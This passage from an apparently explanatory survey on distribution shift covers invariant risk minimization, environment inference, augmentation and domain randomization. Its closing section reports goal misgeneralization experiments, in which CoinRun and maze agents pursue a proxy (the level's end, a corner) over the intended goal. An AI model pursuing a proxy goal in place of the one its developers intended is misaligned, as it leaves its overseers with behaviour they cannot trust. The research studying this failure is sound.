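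Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than training environments, so the linear guarantee would rarely apply. For nonlinear models, they do not identify a number of environments that would be enough. The nearly invariant classifier from the previous section behaves well close to the training environments but like an ordinarily trained classifier far from them. With 100 environmental features, ten training environments and the same setting of $\epsilon = 2$, it matches the ordinary classifier on more than 99.9% of test inputs when the test environment is about 44 away from every class mean in training. A typical input lies about 10 from its own class mean.

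They conclude that the training environments must roughly cover the range of possible environments, and that ordinary training should then do about as well. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. They cite other work arguing that IRM can have an advantage when environments overlap substantially. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about environments like the 90% and 70% ones in the opening example, which contain the same kinds of input in different proportions.

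### Can structural assumptions reduce the number?

These thresholds reflect the limits of particular methods, and a method that uses more of the data's structure can work with fewer environments. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) show this in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, using the same linear model as Rosenfeld and colleagues. They need one more environment than there are spurious dimensions when they compare only the averages of the features, but only two environments when they compare covariances, which describe how the features spread and vary together.

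Suppose the covariance method is applied to one invariant feature, with a variance of 1 in both environments, and two spurious features, with a variance of 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second. Subtracting the first set of variances from the second gives 0, 3 and 3, and the classifier is then trained only on the feature with a difference of zero, which is the invariant one. Two environments are enough under the model's assumption that the spurious variance changes by the same amount in every direction. If it does not change at all, every difference is zero and the method cannot separate the features. If, contrary to the assumption, one spurious feature kept a variance of 2 in both environments, its difference would also be zero and the classifier would be trained on it too.

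Wang and colleagues also show that more classes can reduce the number of environments needed. With $k$ classes, comparing two environments gives $k$ differences in averages instead of one, so about $d_s/k + 1$ environments are enough for $d_s$ spurious dimensions. With 100 spurious dimensions, ten classes reduce the number needed from 101 to 11. This assumes that the averages for different classes and environments all point in new directions until they span the spurious dimensions. An environment that repeats the averages of an earlier one violates this assumption.

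*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed to roughly the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. In each round, its algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariances match across the group, which removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions. It changes groups between rounds because a misleading combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The algorithm requires the number of invariant dimensions as an input.

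This guarantee assumes that each environment adds independent random variation to the covariance of the spurious features, so every spurious direction varies. Even then, IRM can fail when environments do not outnumber spurious dimensions. The better methods need fewer environments because they extract more information from each one, but every spurious direction must still vary in some statistic that the method compares.

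### Experiments with more and less varied environments

Zhou and colleagues tested IRM on ColoredMNIST with different values of $\gamma$, the difference between environments in how often the colour is flipped relative to the label. This difference is a practical stand-in for the formal definition of $\gamma$. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| $\gamma$ | Training images | Ordinary training | IRM |
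|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Accuracy rises with $\gamma$, as the theory predicts. But ordinary training, which ignores the environment labels, gains almost as much as IRM (0.22 against 0.23), probably because changing $\gamma$ also changed the pooled data. If the flip rates in two equally large environments differ by 0.8, one must be at most 0.2 and the other at least 0.8, so their average lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Colour then predicts little in the pooled data, so even ordinary training should rely on it little. The increase in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that IRM benefits from more varied environments.

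IRM's lead at $\gamma = 0$ also needs explaining, because the environments there provide no information about which feature is spurious. Zhou and colleagues do not offer a reason. The penalty may act as a general regularizer. It discourages overconfident and underconfident outputs, which could reduce overfitting on 2,000 images even if both environments have the same distribution. Tuning the penalty could also have favoured IRM. Chance differences between the two samples probably contributed little. If each environment had 1,000 images and a match rate of 90%, the rates in the two samples would typically differ by only about one percentage point.

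The result does not contradict the theorem. Colour is a stable correlate in this experiment, so some training images have a colour that conflicts with the label, and a model can learn from them without comparing environments. The theorem rules out identifying the invariant feature by comparing identical environments, but it does not imply that every training method performs equally badly. Running IRM on random halves of a single dataset would show how much of its lead comes from regularization.

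Zhou and colleagues also report gains on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 0.74 to 0.86 with IRM and from 0.68 to 0.84 with ordinary training. However, the experiment compared a shared spurious bias of 0.9 with one of zero, so it mainly measures the benefit of weakening the correlation.

An experiment in *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly how small the difference can be. In its synthetic data, the invariant feature matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second half. The researchers gave IRM the correct division into halves and tested it in four environments, including some where the spurious correlation was reversed.

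| Spurious match rate in the second half | Ordinary training, worst accuracy | IRM, worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.3% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 42.0% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 76.5% |

The pooled correlation also changes here, which partly explains why ordinary training gets worse. But IRM's lead grows from 28 to 53 percentage points, and a difference of about ten points between the halves is still enough for IRM to do fairly well. There is only one spurious feature, so the problem of stable combinations does not arise.

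Zhou and colleagues also used synthetic data to check directly whether an algorithm selects the right features. Their default setting had 20 features, four of them invariant, and four environments. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct selections from 0.20 to 1.00. A random choice of four features would also score 0.20 on average, so the algorithm showed no advantage over chance at the smaller separation. Other changes had smaller effects. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 0.70 to 1.00, and making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise increased it from 0.75 to 0.93.

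Four environments were enough in this experiment, although satisfying the rank condition would take 17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Each feature was either entirely invariant or entirely spurious, so an algorithm could check the features one at a time instead of ruling out every combination of them.

### A computational barrier

Even if the environments differ enough to identify the invariant features, finding those features may take too much computation. An exhaustive search for four invariant features has to examine 4,845 combinations if there are 20 features in total, and about 65 million if there are 200. In synthetic experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the best efficient algorithm needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

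Even when the data are sufficient to identify an invariant direction, there may be no polynomial-time algorithm that can find it. The proof uses datasets with a single invariant direction, which exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of samples. Two environments are enough, provided the spurious correlation differs between them. But any algorithm that found the direction in polynomial time would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, which requires finding a few informative variables among many others. The proof relies on the assumption that this problem is intractable.

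The barrier depends on this assumption, which does not follow from established results, although related problems are widely believed to be hard. The barrier also applies to specially constructed worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make the task easier, such as spurious features whose correlations change visibly.

### Can an algorithm infer the environments?

Another reply is that a developer may have varied data without knowing which example came from which environment, and that an algorithm could recover the division. Lin and colleagues show that this is impossible in general without additional assumptions or information. They give two ways of generating the same pooled data:

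- Feature A is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time. Feature B is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Feature B is invariant and matches the label 85% of the time. Feature A is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the environments are equally large, A matches the label 75% of the time in the pooled data and B matches it 85% of the time, whichever description is true. Every combination of A, B and the label is equally common under both descriptions, so a learner trained only on the pooled data must return the same model under both. That model will rely on a spurious feature under at least one of them. IRM can distinguish the two descriptions by using the environment labels.

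Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method that relies on the additional assumption that an ordinary model will use the spurious feature. They first train such a model, then divide the data into the two groups for which it most strongly violates the invariance condition, and train an invariant model on those groups. If the first model uses only the spurious feature, the best division separates the majority of examples that follow the correlation from the minority that break it. The spurious feature then matches the label in 100% of one group and 0% of the other, the largest possible difference.

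The method works well when the assumption holds. It reached 68.4% test accuracy on ColoredMNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. It also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, although the training data contained only 56 images of water birds on land.

Lin and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by building a variant of ColoredMNIST in which colour is the invariant feature and shape is the spurious one. The table shows test accuracy after they reversed the spurious correlation.

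| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference relied on shape in both datasets, so it failed when shape was spurious. Creager and colleagues found a related weakness when they reduced label noise in the original dataset. With less than 10% noise, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the ordinary model learned shape and environment inference performed poorly.

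The method cannot work when a spurious feature always matches the label, because there are no counterexamples to split off. If the labels are noisy and the spurious feature always matches the invariant feature instead, both features will disagree with the label in exactly the same images, so the split makes them look equally unstable.

The inferred groups can also differ in their class proportions. Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove that when the proportions differ, a model that satisfies the invariance condition cannot be free of the spurious feature. When the researchers applied environment inference to MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the ratio between two of the classes was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

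Lin and colleagues instead infer the environments from additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. In the synthetic experiment above, using only the time of each example matched IRM with known environments almost exactly. Another test was to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. Using one attribute of each person gave a worst accuracy of 47.6%, the same as ordinary training, while using seven gave 67.3%. The information has to divide the data so that the spurious correlation differs between the parts, and choosing it takes some prior knowledge. Lin and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if no division does this, the best solution keeps the spurious feature.

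### Returning nothing instead of the lowest-risk solution

IRM returns a model even when the environments do not identify the invariant features. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead tests every set of input variables to see whether the target has the same relation to that set in all environments, and returns only the variables that appear in every set that passes. As Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that each environment results from interventions on a causal system, and that no intervention changes how the target depends on its direct causes.

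The table below applies both methods to a problem like ColoredMNIST, assuming unlimited data. The shape causes the label, and the colour follows the label except in the last row. The sets tested include the empty set, which passes if the label is equally common in all environments.

| Training environments | Sets that pass | Invariant causal prediction | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | All four, including the empty set | Nothing | Shape and colour |
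| Shapes occur at different rates, colour matches the label 90% of the time in both | Shape; shape and colour | Shape | Shape and colour |
| Shapes occur at different rates, colour matches 90% and 70% of the time | Shape | Shape | Shape |
| Shapes occur at different rates, colour always matches the shape | Shape; colour; shape and colour | Nothing | Any of the three |

When the environments are identical, invariant causal prediction returns the empty set, so the developer can see that the data are not enough to identify the spurious feature. IRM selects the lowest-risk solution that satisfies its invariance constraint, and a stable correlate lowers the risk. In the second row, invariant causal prediction can exclude a stable correlate even if its relation to the label never changes, because other differences between the environments are enough to establish that shape matters. In the last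 row, colour is tied to shape, so the method returns neither.

This caution can leave the method without a usable predictor. If the environments differed only in how often colour matched the label, the empty set would still pass and the method would return nothing, while IRM would correctly choose shape. The method also needs meaningful variables to test. Kamath and colleagues note that its causal assumptions are unlikely to hold for an image's pixels, although they might hold for the hidden variables behind them. IRM tries to learn such variables from the pixels, but it lacks the same guarantee.

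Zhang, Lyle and colleagues adapted the approach to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). A block MDP is a decision problem in which a simple hidden state generates the more complex observations, such as images, that the agent sees. The environments share hidden states and dynamics but differ in what the agent observes. The method looks for the variables that influence present or future reward. It treats each environment as an intervention on one of the observed variables, and assumes that no intervention changes how the reward depends on its causes.

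In CoinRun, environments with different backgrounds would help show that the background does not affect the reward, but they would not separate the coin from the end of the level.

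## Can augmentation and domain randomization supply the missing variation?

Comparing environments helps only if the available data already differ in the right way. With augmentation and domain randomization, the developer creates the differences. Both techniques can separate a nuisance feature from the target if the developer varies that feature, even if it was constant or tied to the target in the original data. Their effect on features the developer did not think to vary is less clear.

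### What augmentation keeps and what it discards

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, addresses this for a common way of training without labels. The developer alters each image at random and trains an encoder, a network that outputs a representation, to give the original and the altered version similar representations. On its own, this would reward an encoder that gives every image the same output. The objective therefore has a second term that rewards variety across images:

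$$\min_g \ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2\right] - H(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered version, $g$ is the encoder, and $H$ is the entropy of the representation, a measure of how spread out its values are.

The theorem treats each image as generated from hidden factors, such as an object's shape, its position and the direction of the light. It calls the factors that the augmentation may change "style" and the ones it never changes "content". Under the theorem's assumptions, an encoder that minimizes the objective keeps all information about content and does not respond to style.

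The proof first rules out dependence on style factors, because such dependence would sometimes give the two versions of an image different representations and raise the first term above its minimum of zero. A representation that depends only on content keeps that term at zero however much content it includes. Including more content allows more entropy, so the best encoder includes all of it.

Under these definitions, the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content (von Kügelgen et al.), regardless of the task. Suppose the developer of the cup robot shifts the colours of the images and changes nothing else. Colour is then style, and the encoder discards it. The cup's shape and the lamp's position are both content, so the encoder keeps the lamp's position as faithfully as the shape. If the robot later has to pick out the red cup from several others, it will lack the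 colour information it needs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

The final classifier does not have to use a nuisance that the representation keeps. But if the lamp and the cup always occur together in the labelled data too, the classifier can fit those data equally well using either one.

The theorem assumes that the hidden factors vary continuously and that none is an exact function of the others. Content and style may be correlated, but a feature that is constant or fully determined by other features violates these assumptions. For example, if the lamp never moves in training, responding to its position neither raises nor lowers the entropy, so the theorem does not determine how the encoder will react when the lamp moves in deployment.

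Each style factor must also have some chance of changing, and it must be able to change to any nearby value. The size of the representation must match the number of content factors. In experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with spare capacity stored some of the style in it, because this increases entropy.

### When an unvaried background displaces the object

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested these ideas on rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. They knew the value of every hidden factor, so they could measure how well each one could be recovered from the representation. They created the second version of an image either by editing the picture, as developers usually do, or by changing a factor in the renderer. In the table, 1 means that a factor is fully recoverable. For the object class, guessing among seven kinds would be right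 about 0.14 of the time.

| Change between versions | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and edited colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Hues changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Positions changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The background hue behaves as the theorem predicts. The encoder discarded it whenever the augmentation changed colours and kept it almost perfectly otherwise.

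Cropping doesn't change an object's class, such as teapot or hare, so the class should be content. Yet the encoder lost it when trained with small crops alone. Two crops of the same picture share a background colour, and the encoder could match them by this colour without recognizing the object. In this experiment, the unvaried nuisance displaced the feature that the developer wanted. Once the augmentation also changed the colours, this shortcut disappeared and the class became fully recoverable.

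The theory does not predict this effect, partly because edited pictures do not meet its assumptions. Editing can produce pictures that the renderer never would, and it often changes several factors together. For example, rotating a whole picture also moves the object within it. The score for the object's position was 0.17 with this edit and 0.53 when the renderer rotated the object itself.

Changing factors in the renderer always preserved the class. But this more precise control did not help with factors that stayed the same, since background hue still scored 0.97 when only the positions changed. Domain randomization also lets the developer control which factors change, so it has the same limit.

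### Domain randomization step by step

The 2017 experiment by Tobin and colleagues tested the effect of individual factors unusually clearly. They built simple models of eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube, and placed a simulated camera roughly where the real one stood. They then randomly changed the scene for every training image. They gave each surface a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, and put between 0 and 10 other objects, called distractors, on the table. They also moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and turned it by up to 0.1 radians.

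The simulator supplied the object's exact position as the label, and a separate network for each kind of object learned to predict it. The researchers tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each object. The object was alone in 20 of these, with distractors in 20 and partly hidden in 20.

To find out which variation mattered, they removed one kind at a time. The table gives the average error in centimetres on real photographs, with 20,000 training images in each case.

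| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Removing the distractors had by far the largest effect. Without them, every training image showed exactly one object on the table, so "find the cone" and "find whatever is on the table" gave the same answer. The network did almost as well as before on objects that stood alone, but its error was four times as large when other objects were present. The textures, lights and camera still varied in this version, but learning to cope with those changes did not teach the network to ignore a second object.

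A detector trained with one set of distractors also worked with another. The researchers trained it to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then surrounded the real can with other food items that were absent from its training data. A robot using the detector picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials.

The amount of variation also mattered. When Tobin and colleagues trained on 10,000 images, performance fell significantly if they used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images in total, so repeating textures with objects in new positions was a poor substitute for new textures.

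The table's height was fixed in the simulation, so it was a constant feature. Suppose the camera looks down at 45 degrees and the network infers an object's position from where it appears in the image. If the real table is 5 cm higher than the simulated one, an object on it appears where an object 5 cm further away would have appeared in training. The network would then make a horizontal error of 5 cm, several times the average error in the experiment. The object's size in the image might allow some correction, but nothing in training would have taught the network to make it.

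### Clutter that the simulator never produced

The same experiment also showed, however, that a feature can be absent throughout training and do no visible harm when it appears. The real photographs all showed tape and wires on the floor, but the simulator never placed any objects there. The detectors were still accurate, and Tobin and colleagues concluded that simulated floor clutter was unnecessary.

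The most likely explanation is that the simulator did vary the floor by giving it random colours and patterns unrelated to the target's position, even though it added no objects there. To the network, a wire on the floor changes the colour of some floor pixels, and training had already changed those pixels in many other ways. The target was also always on the table, so the network could do well by ignoring the floor.

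Distractors on the table are different because they occupy the area where the target could be and have the kind of shape the network responds to. Randomizing textures did not make the network robust to them.

The experiment does not settle whether this explanation is right, because every photograph contained the clutter and the researchers did not report a detector trained with a plain floor. The result does show that a designer's list of randomized factors can understate what training covers. "Floor clutter" was not on the list, but "floor texture" changed the same part of the image.

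Such overlap is hard to count on. In the cup-placing experiment by Jin and colleagues, randomizing only the lighting raised the success rate slightly, while randomizing all five factors raised it far more. Lighting and background texture both affect the colours in an image, yet training with varied lighting alone was not enough to make the robot reliable.

### When a factor is on the list but the range is too narrow

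A factor can be randomized and still not vary enough. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues had this problem in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), when they trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI entirely in simulation. One network estimated the cube's position from camera images, and another, the control policy, moved the fingers.

Randomization greatly reduced the vision network's errors on real images. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4.0 degrees in simulation but 128.8 degrees on real images, about as bad as random guessing, which would give an average error of about 126 degrees. With randomization, the average errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

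For the control policy, the researchers first used a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real robot. An older policy from the same laboratory had averaged 18.8 on the robot, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed.

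They then developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges during training:

1. Training starts with a single simulated environment. For the control policy, its settings come from measurements of the real robot.
2. The algorithm regularly sets one factor, such as friction, to the upper or lower end of its current range and draws the other factors at random.
3. After 240 such tests of one end of the range, it calculates the average number of successes.
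4. If the average is at least 20, the range widens slightly at that end. If it is 10 or less, the range shrinks.

The process repeats for every factor, so the simulated environments become more varied as the policy improves. The table compares three of the resulting policies on the block task, each tested in ten trials on the robot.

| Randomization | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
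|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, on environments close to those the manual policy had trained in, so this test did not predict which policy would work on the robot. By the researchers' measure, the ranges in the second row were at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual ones, averaged across factors. The two policies had the same training settings apart from the distribution of environments, but the difference in their results on the robot could come from the choice of factors as well as the width of the ranges. The last policy also had more computing power and much longer training, so its higher score does not measure the effect of wider ranges alone.

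Domain randomization did not make the control policy ignore the physical factors. Akkaya and colleagues could tell from the policy's memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the current cube was larger or smaller than average. The policy also became faster within a trial. In simulation, it eventually took about 4 seconds to flip the Rubik's cube, roughly 1.6 seconds less than for the first flip. It apparently estimated the properties of its environment and adjusted its movements accordingly.

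Success after randomization does not prove invariance, because a policy may handle a varied factor well by learning to measure it. This is desirable for a factor such as size, which should affect how the hand moves but not the goal of the movement.

### What the theoretical guarantees assume

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse how well such a policy should perform. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ possible environments and assume that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across them. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the best possible return in the real environment and the return that a policy $\pi$ achieves there:

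$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

The central step in their proof assumes that some policy falls short of the best return by at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments. Its total shortfall is then at most $MC$. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's total shortfall is also at most $MC$. No shortfall can be negative, so the policy falls short by at most $MC$ in any single environment. If the real environment is one of the $M$, the gap is therefore at most $MC$.

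The argument requires the real environment to be in the simulated set, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. If it is not, the total contains no term for it, so the proof gives no bound.

The full result for a finite set also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. The gap is then at most of the order of

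$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. This grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Leaving the logarithm aside, an episode 100 times as long has a bound on the loss per step that is one tenth as large. The policy needs its memory for this, because it has to work out which of the environments it is in.

The bound also grows as more factors are randomized. If each factor has ten possible settings, adding one factor multiplies $M$ by 10 and the bound by about 32. The true gap may grow more slowly, but Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of environments, every policy has a gap of at least the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, which would grow about threefold. Randomizing everything in response to uncertainty therefore makes the learning problem harder.

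Most simulators have continuous settings, so the number of environments is infinite. The bound then depends on how often the simulator produces an environment close to the real one:

$$\text{Gap} \le \frac{C}{\nu} + L\epsilon$$

Here $\nu$ is the probability of drawing an environment within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's return can change with that distance. If 1% of the simulated environments are within $\epsilon$, the first term is $100C$. If the real table is well above any simulated height, none are within $\epsilon$, so $\nu$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

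The real environment need not be in the set exactly if the policy's return changes slowly with the mismatched factor, because a small mismatch then causes only a small loss. But the objective does not control how quickly the return changes with a factor that was constant in training, such as $x_2$ in the earlier linear example, so even a small mismatch in that factor may cause a large loss.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that uses real data to choose the simulator's settings. The method fits a distribution of settings to recordings of the real system, each containing a state, an action and the state that followed. They prove that with enough data, the fitted distribution converges on the true settings.

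Fickinger and colleagues' main theorem still assumes that the real system is one of the possible simulators. It also requires every recorded transition to have positive probability under every distribution the method might choose, although they outline a weaker version of this condition. Finally, it assumes that no other distribution of settings reproduces the real behaviour.

The last condition can fail in the same way that identifying a tied feature can. Suppose a robot always pushes a sliding block with a force of 10 newtons. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², a 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 accelerates at 5 m/s², and so does a 2 kg block without friction. Any number of recordings with this force would fit both descriptions. A push of 20 newtons would distinguish them, because the first block would accelerate at 15 m/s² and the second at 10 m/s².

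Real recordings can also expose a factor that the designer forgot, if none of the simulators can reproduce a recorded movement. But a simulator with enough random noise may still assign the movement a small probability, and the fitting method may then compensate for the missing factor by choosing wrong values for the factors the simulator does include. Recordings also cover only situations the robot has already met.

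### Perturbations for effects that nobody modelled

The best reply to this limitation is that designers can vary a factor's effects without naming it. Akkaya and colleagues point out that automatic domain randomization cannot vary an effect missing from the simulator, so they added a general source of disturbance, which they call a random network adversary.

At the start of each training episode, they create a neural network with random weights and keep it unchanged until the episode ends. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the state of the cube. It interferes in two ways. First, it outputs its own motor commands, which the simulator mixes with those of the policy:

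$$a = (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{adv}}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the command that reaches the motors is 90% the policy's and 10% the adversary's. Second, the adversary applies forces and twists to the cube. Automatic domain randomization adjusts the strength of both disturbances during training, and the strength can differ between joints and between parts of the cube.

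The adversary's output depends on the state of the hand and the cube, so it acts like an unknown but consistent fault, such as a finger that always pulls to one side in a certain position. The fault is not modelled on any particular defect, and a new network in each episode produces a different one. A policy that succeeds with many such networks has been trained to cope with errors in its model of the hand, whatever their cause.

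Akkaya and colleagues also tried purely random disturbances and adversaries trained to make the policy fail, but random networks transferred best to other simulated environments. The researchers attribute this to diversity, since a trained adversary is stronger but less varied.

The finished system coped with several conditions absent from its training. The researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips in each condition, but the researchers did not quantify these tests.

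Over 10,000 simulated trials, the policy failed much more often just after a random joint stopped working mid-trial. Its failure rate then fell as it adapted, but it never fully regained its earlier performance. A broken joint is not on the list of randomized factors, but the adversary could take over much of the control of a single joint, which is a related problem. This may be another case, like the floor clutter, where variation in one factor prepared the model for a different factor that affects it in a similar way.

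It is uncertain how much of this robustness came from the adversary. Randomizing friction, size and mass over wide ranges could also have contributed, as could the policy's ability to adapt during a trial. The comparison that favoured random networks was between simulated environments, so it does not measure how much they helped on the real hand.

Other results suggest that general disturbances were no substitute for an accurate simulator. In the real hand, the last two joints of each finger are linked, and the end of the finger bends after the middle part, but the original simulation moved both joints by about the same amount. After the researchers corrected this and calibrated the simulated joints against the real ones, the average number of successful rotations on the robot rose from 4.8 to 14.3, using a simplified cube with only two turning faces. Each average comes from only ten trials,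 but the difference is large.

The complete system was also unreliable. A full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, takes 43 moves. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed the scramble in 2 of 10 trials. In all 10 trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, the average fell to 12.8 moves and no trial reached 43.

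Random forces change how the hand and the cube move, so they cannot prepare a vision network for an unfamiliar sticker or reflection. Akkaya and colleagues trained the vision network separately, with its own list of variations in lighting, materials, camera position and image distortion. A developer could also add general disturbances to images, but these would vary only the image properties they act on.

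General disturbances also leave the reward unchanged. If the intended goal and a proxy goal coincide in every simulated episode, pushing the agent at random makes it better at reaching both. In CoinRun, the coin would still be at the end of every level if the agent practised with faulty controls.

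## How much variation separated the goal from its proxy in reinforcement learning experiments?

Designers can separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin in some training levels. Several experiments have tested how often, or how far, the goal has to move in training before the agent learns to pursue it. The amount of variation needed differed widely between tasks.

### CoinRun

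In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin is the only reward, and touching it ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues usually trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In their version of the game, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

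The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each test level. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had trained on 100,000 different levels, and running to the end had reached the coin in all of them.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing the coin apparently influenced its behavior somewhat.

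They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a set share of the levels. A share of 2%, or 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted an error as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reached the end without the coin, so deaths and getting stuck did not affect the figures.

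An agent that misses the coin in 2% of levels loses only 0.2 of the 10 points on average. But heading towards the coin loses no reward in the other 98%, where the coin is at the end of the level. So even a small incentive can determine which of the two goals the agent learns, as in the simplified CoinRun model.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the experiment did not test shares between zero and 2%, so it does not show how few levels would have been enough.

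### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Their agent also ran to the end if the coin had always been at the end in training. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests it collected coins only by accident. Videos on the companion page *coinrun videos* show this agent dodging monsters on its way to the end, where the episode times out without a reward.

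Another agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level. Shah and colleagues placed each coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so about two thirds of the training coins were away from the end. At test time, this agent collected coins anywhere in the level, although it had never trained with one in the first 80%.

### Cheese in a corner region

A similar change was much less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

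Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved the agent's performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because the exact corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

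| Experiment | Goal's position in training | Behaviour when the goal could be anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Always at the end | Agent mostly ran past the coin |
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Anywhere in 2% of levels, otherwise at the end | Agent collected the coin far more often |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | In the last fifth of every level | Agent collected the coin |
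| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | In a region around the corner | Agent relied on location unless the region was quite large |

### Why was a narrow range enough in one game but not the other?

The 2% result is easier to explain because the moved coins, though rare, could be anywhere in the level, so training covered the same range of positions as the test. The agent trained with coins in the last fifth and the agent trained with cheese near the corner both had to generalize to positions outside their training range, and only the CoinRun agent did so reliably. No experiment has compared these two cases directly, so the explanations below are conjecture.

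CoinRun may be an easier test. The agent starts at the left end, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that runs right and takes the coin when it comes into view will find it wherever it is in the level. The corresponding rule in the maze is to go to the upper right and take any cheese nearby, which fails if the cheese is at the lower left. If this explanation is correct, the CoinRun agent may have kept part of the proxy goal. Starting it in the middle of a level with the coin behind it would help test this.

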